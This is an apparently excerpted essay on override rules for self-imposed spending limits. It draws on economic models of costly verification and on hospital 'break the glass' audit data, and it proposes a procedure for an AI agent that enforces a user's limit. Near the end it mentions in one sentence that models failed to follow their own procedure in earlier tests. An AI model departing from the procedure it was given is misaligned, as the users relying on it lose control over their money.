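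Let *q* be the yearly chance of an emergency, *L* the loss from strict enforcement and *e* the share of that loss the override prevents. Let *N* be the number of temptations and *v* the value of stopping each one. The override does more good than harm if the share of temptations it lets through is below *eqL*/(*Nv*).

| Loss in an emergency | Yearly gain from the override | It pays if it lets through fewer than |
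|---|---|---|
| $500 | $90 | 3% of temptations |
| $1,000 | $180 | 6% |
| $5,000 | $900 | 30% |
| $10,000 | $1,800 | 60% |
| $20,000 | $3,600 | Any share |

If the loss is more than about $16,700, the override is worth having even if it lets through every temptation, because she would be better off with no restriction at all. If the loss is $500, the override is worth having only if she almost never misuses it, so a missed sale rarely justifies one.

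She can also use the rule to compare two overrides. Suppose self-certification prevents 90% of the emergency loss but lets through 25% of temptations. Requiring her sister's agreement prevents only 60%, because her sister is sometimes out of reach, but lets through 5%. With a $5,000 loss, self-certification gains her $900 and costs her $750, leaving $150 a year. Requiring her sister's agreement gains her $600 and costs her $150, leaving $450. The stricter override is better for losses below $10,000, and the easier one is better for losses above that.

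These are averages, and a user's own experience may mislead her. In four years out of five she has no emergency, so self-certification only costs her money. About a third of such users would go five years without an emergency, and could reasonably feel that the override had been a mistake. The averages also treat a $5,000 loss as only 333 times as bad as a $15 one. Somebody without savings or credit should use a larger figure, since she might lose her home as a result.

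The share of temptations that an override lets through is the hardest number to estimate in advance, and it can grow as people get used to the override.

### Paying for a check

Checking whether an emergency is real lets an enforcer help without giving in to every convincing story, but it takes someone's time. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, worked out when checking is worthwhile. They started from the theory behind the minimum-savings rule for locked savings, which assumes that nobody can verify a need, and changed it so that the enforcer can pay for a check that reveals the truth.

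One of Halac and Yared's applications is self-control. A person sets spending limits for her later self, who will know more about her needs but will also want to spend too much. If checking those needs is easy enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. She can spend freely up to a limit. If her need is far enough above the limit, she can ask for a check, and if it confirms the need, she gets the amount her earlier self would have thought right.

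Suppose the limit is $200 and a check takes an hour of her sister's time, worth $20. She might want to exceed the limit for three purchases:

- Boots that suit her slightly better than a $200 pair cost $215. Doing without them costs her $5 in comfort, so a $20 check is not worth it, and she gets no exception.
- A flight home to her father costs $600, and missing it would be as bad as losing $5,000. Her sister checks, and the agent buys the $600 seat, but not the $1,500 one with more legroom.
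- A coat she doesn't need costs $400. A check would show that there is no emergency, so she gains nothing by asking for one.

If she asks only in real emergencies, she needs one check every five years, which costs an average of $4 a year. Even if she also made ten false claims a year, the extra checks would cost $200, well below the $750 she loses when self-certification lets through a quarter of her temptations.

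Halac and Yared proved that checking every request is never best, however easy the checks are. Checking only large needs also restrains people with smaller ones, who can no longer pretend that theirs are large. Their rule therefore allows some small wrongful blocks by design, like the one over the boots.

If checks are more expensive, it may be better to check only middling requests and let the largest through unchecked. The unchecked spending must then be so high that someone with a middling need would rather be checked than ask for it. This works only if the enforcer will allow that spending even when it can see that it is excessive. Few friends would do that, and a sensible AI agent would probably reconsider too. Halac and Yared showed that if the enforcer cannot commit to this, the escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile at all. The published version, *Commitment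 versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), keeps the main result for cheap checks.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) can help an enforcer decide which claims to check. It studies a decision-maker such as a chief executive hearing claims from several interested board members. In the model, she should check a claim only if it would change her decision, and give less weight to claims that are costly to check. Likewise, a spending agent needn't call a hospital about a $40 taxi within the limit, or about a transfer to a stranger that it would refuse whatever the hospital said.

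In Halac and Yared's main model, a check always finds the truth and has a fixed cost. In an emergency, the delay from checking may do more harm than the expense. If the hospital's records office doesn't open until Monday and the flight leaves tonight, even a perfectly accurate check would come too late.

### Hospital staff who could override the rules

Hospitals keep unusually good records of how often people use an override. Electronic record systems limit which staff can open a patient's file. According to Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need to be able to bypass them in an emergency. Many systems have a "break the glass" function that opens the file at once and records the access so somebody can review it later.

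These rules are not a precommitment, because they restrict staff, not the patient. But staff can usually override them by certifying for themselves that the override is justified, and they are trained professionals who know that the system is recording them.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital system's logs and concluded that staff overrode the access rules too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for overrides to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, as about 45% of the system's users had done.

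Røstad later counted overrides at eight Norwegian hospitals over one month, and *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, gives the figures. The hospitals had a general override, for legitimate work that the access rules did not allow for, and another reserved for emergencies. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, or for 17% of all the records they viewed, and the emergency override 67 times.

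The general override was therefore used about 800 times as often as the emergency one. Most of its uses were probably part of ordinary care, since patients move between departments faster than administrators can update the rules. Røstad's remedy was to match access to the course of a patient's treatment, so that staff would need fewer exceptions. Similarly, a user who has to override her spending limit every month for the same train fare needs a better limit, and making the override harder would only annoy her.

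Systems also tend to make the emergency override harder to use. According to Hystad, staff commonly have to give a reason, retype their password and repeat the request for each part of the file. These steps may have helped keep its use low, though true emergencies are also rarer than departmental transfers.

### Why later review fails

Suppose a reviewer has time to examine 50 overrides a month. If staff use the override 67 times in a month, she can examine three-quarters of them, and anyone who looks up a neighbour's file runs a serious risk of being caught. If they use it 54,096 times, she can examine fewer than one in 1,000, so the log hardly deters anyone, even though it is just as complete.

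Larger systems are even harder to review. Staff at the University of Michigan Health System generated more than four million access records in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011).

When overriding becomes routine, staff also stop giving useful reasons. Hystad cites a project at Oslo's Rikshospitalet that found that a third of the most frequent users of the override did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. The same happens with prescription warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. Very few typed their own reason, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

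Software can make review manageable by picking out accesses for people to check. *Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes that a program look for an ordinary explanation for each access, so that people review only the unexplained ones. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, described by Hystad, a program scored about 7.3 million accesses for unusual patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. Such software can miss misuse that looks like normal work.

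Australia's experience shows that review can fail even when overrides are rare. Patients can set an access code on their national health record, My Health Record, and clinicians can override it if someone faces a serious threat. *Implementation of the My Health Record System*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO), found that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. Only 8.2% of these overrides involved a record on which the patient had set access controls. In the other cases, staff had apparently overridden a restriction that did not exist. *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020), from the Australian Digital Health Agency, notes that staff still have to justify those cases, because nothing shows whether the patient had earlier hidden some documents.

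The agency asked for an explanation of every override, but some organisations never replied. Some of the replies it received suggested that staff might have broken the law. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the organisations had told the privacy regulator about any of these possible breaches.

Use had risen to 6,557 overrides in 2022, or about 546 a month. The regulator then surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used the function that year (OAIC, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*). Of the 222 that answered the question about use, 145 said nobody there had used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Only 5% of respondents gave no legally valid reason for access, but others had used the function outside emergencies, for example when the patient was present and had agreed.

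The Australian system has some safeguards that do not depend on clinics reviewing their own logs. Each override lasts five days, after which the patient's restrictions return (OAIC 2024). Patients can also choose to receive a text or email whenever somebody uses the override, as ANMJ's *The break glass function in My Health Record* explains. A patient who gets one message a year is more likely to notice a strange override than a clerk who has thousands to review.

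Logging can also wrongly keep people from information they need. In one Norwegian survey cited by Hystad, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log could identify them. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work.

### A procedure for a personal agent

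The hospital figures suggest that an override works best when people seldom need it and somebody examines each use. An AI agent that holds a user's spending limit could follow these steps:

1. When she sets the limit, ask what she would want in several likely emergencies, such as a relative's illness, a missed connection abroad or a threatened eviction. Save her answers as examples, not as a complete list.
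2. Ask why she wants the limit, and save the reason in her own words.
3. When a request exceeds the limit, work out the smallest release that would meet the need.
4. Ask her what has changed since she set the limit. If the answer could change the decision, check it or ask a person she named in advance.
5. If nobody answers by a deadline she chose in advance, do what she chose for that situation.
6. Tell her the decision at once, log the request and the evidence, and review the log with her on a fixed date.

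The questions in the first step should be specific, because people find it easier to say what they would want if a parent had a stroke than to define an emergency. The agent should ask these questions when the user has no purchase in mind.

A narrow exception does less harm if it is granted by mistake. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes an override for medical files that opens only the records relevant to the patient's emergency, and only on verified evidence. Similarly, an agent enforcing a spending limit can pay the hospital or the airline directly instead of raising the limit. The user then gains little from inventing an emergency, unless she wants a flight or a medical procedure.

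For the fifth step, the best choice depends on which mistake she could undo. If a refundable ticket is available, the agent might buy it and let her cancel in the morning. It should probably refuse to make a bank transfer to someone she has never paid.

The review should cover legitimate requests as well as suspicious ones. If she has used the override twice for the same legitimate purpose, she and the agent can make that purpose an exemption. The log will then contain mostly unexpected requests, which are worth her time to read.

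### The traveller and two false claims

Suppose the stranded traveller's agent had followed this procedure. At the start of the month she told it, "I keep buying clothes I don't need." She said that if either parent went into hospital, she would want to spend up to $1,000 to get home. She named her sister as the person to ask, and told the agent to buy the plane ticket if her sister did not answer within 15 minutes.

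At 7pm on the twelfth day, she asks for a seat on a $600 flight that night. The agent finds no cheaper seat that would get her there in time. It asks what has happened, and she says her father is in intensive care. It messages her sister, who has switched off her phone on the ward. At 7:15 the agent buys the ticket in the traveller's name and tells her so. Her $200 limit still applies to everything else. At the end of the month her sister confirms the story, so there is no need to discuss the log further.

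If the story had been false, the traveller would have a ticket to a city she did not want to visit. Any refund should be subject to the limit again. Otherwise, she could buy a ticket, cancel it and spend the $600 on a coat.

A week later she tells the agent that an airline has lost her suitcase and she needs a $450 coat for a job interview the next day. This is untrue, but the agent does not have to find that out. Even a true story would not justify an exception, because she can buy a presentable coat for less than $200. The agent refuses, offers to look for cheaper coats and logs the request.

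She then says she has a terrible toothache and needs $450 tonight. No dentist will treat her for $200, so this claim could change the decision. The agent offers to find an emergency dentist and pay the bill directly. She asks for the money on her card instead, and the agent refuses. If the toothache were real, she would probably have accepted the offer.

### Weak points of the procedure

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes from hospitals, banks and economic models, whose users have different reasons to lie.

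People can prepare only for emergencies they can imagine. The agent must judge any other emergency by the purpose the user gave for her limit. If it treats her examples as a complete list, it will again enforce the limit too literally. The list also shows the user which false excuses are likely to work if she later wants to get around the limit. Paying a dentist or an airline directly removes much of the temptation to invent an emergency, but a user who craves a holiday in the city where her parents live could still claim a family emergency to get the flight.

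The named person can also cause harm. A partner who controls a woman's money could refuse every request, including one for a hotel room on the night she tries to leave him. She should be able to name two people, and to replace either of them without the other's agreement. The agent should also pay for immediate safety without asking anyone. If a thief takes over her sister's messaging account, he can confirm a false emergency. The agent should look up a hospital's or dentist's payment details itself, and never accept them from the person who confirms the emergency.

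Some users will not ask for help if it means telling a relative why they need money. A woman who needs an abortion or treatment for addiction may prefer to go without the override, much as some Norwegian clinicians avoided files they needed to read. She could choose a doctor or a support worker as her named person for medical costs, but only if she thinks of this when she sets the limit.

The agent may also fail to follow its own procedure, as models did in the office tests. A hard cap in the payment system would limit the damage, and that system could also return refunds to the limited account.

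A user who knows that her sister is asleep by 11pm can exploit the deadline by making her false claims at midnight. After one such claim, the agent could require the sister's answer before buying. But then, as with a phone app's fixed number of overrides, a user who had lied once would find it harder to get home when her father really was ill.
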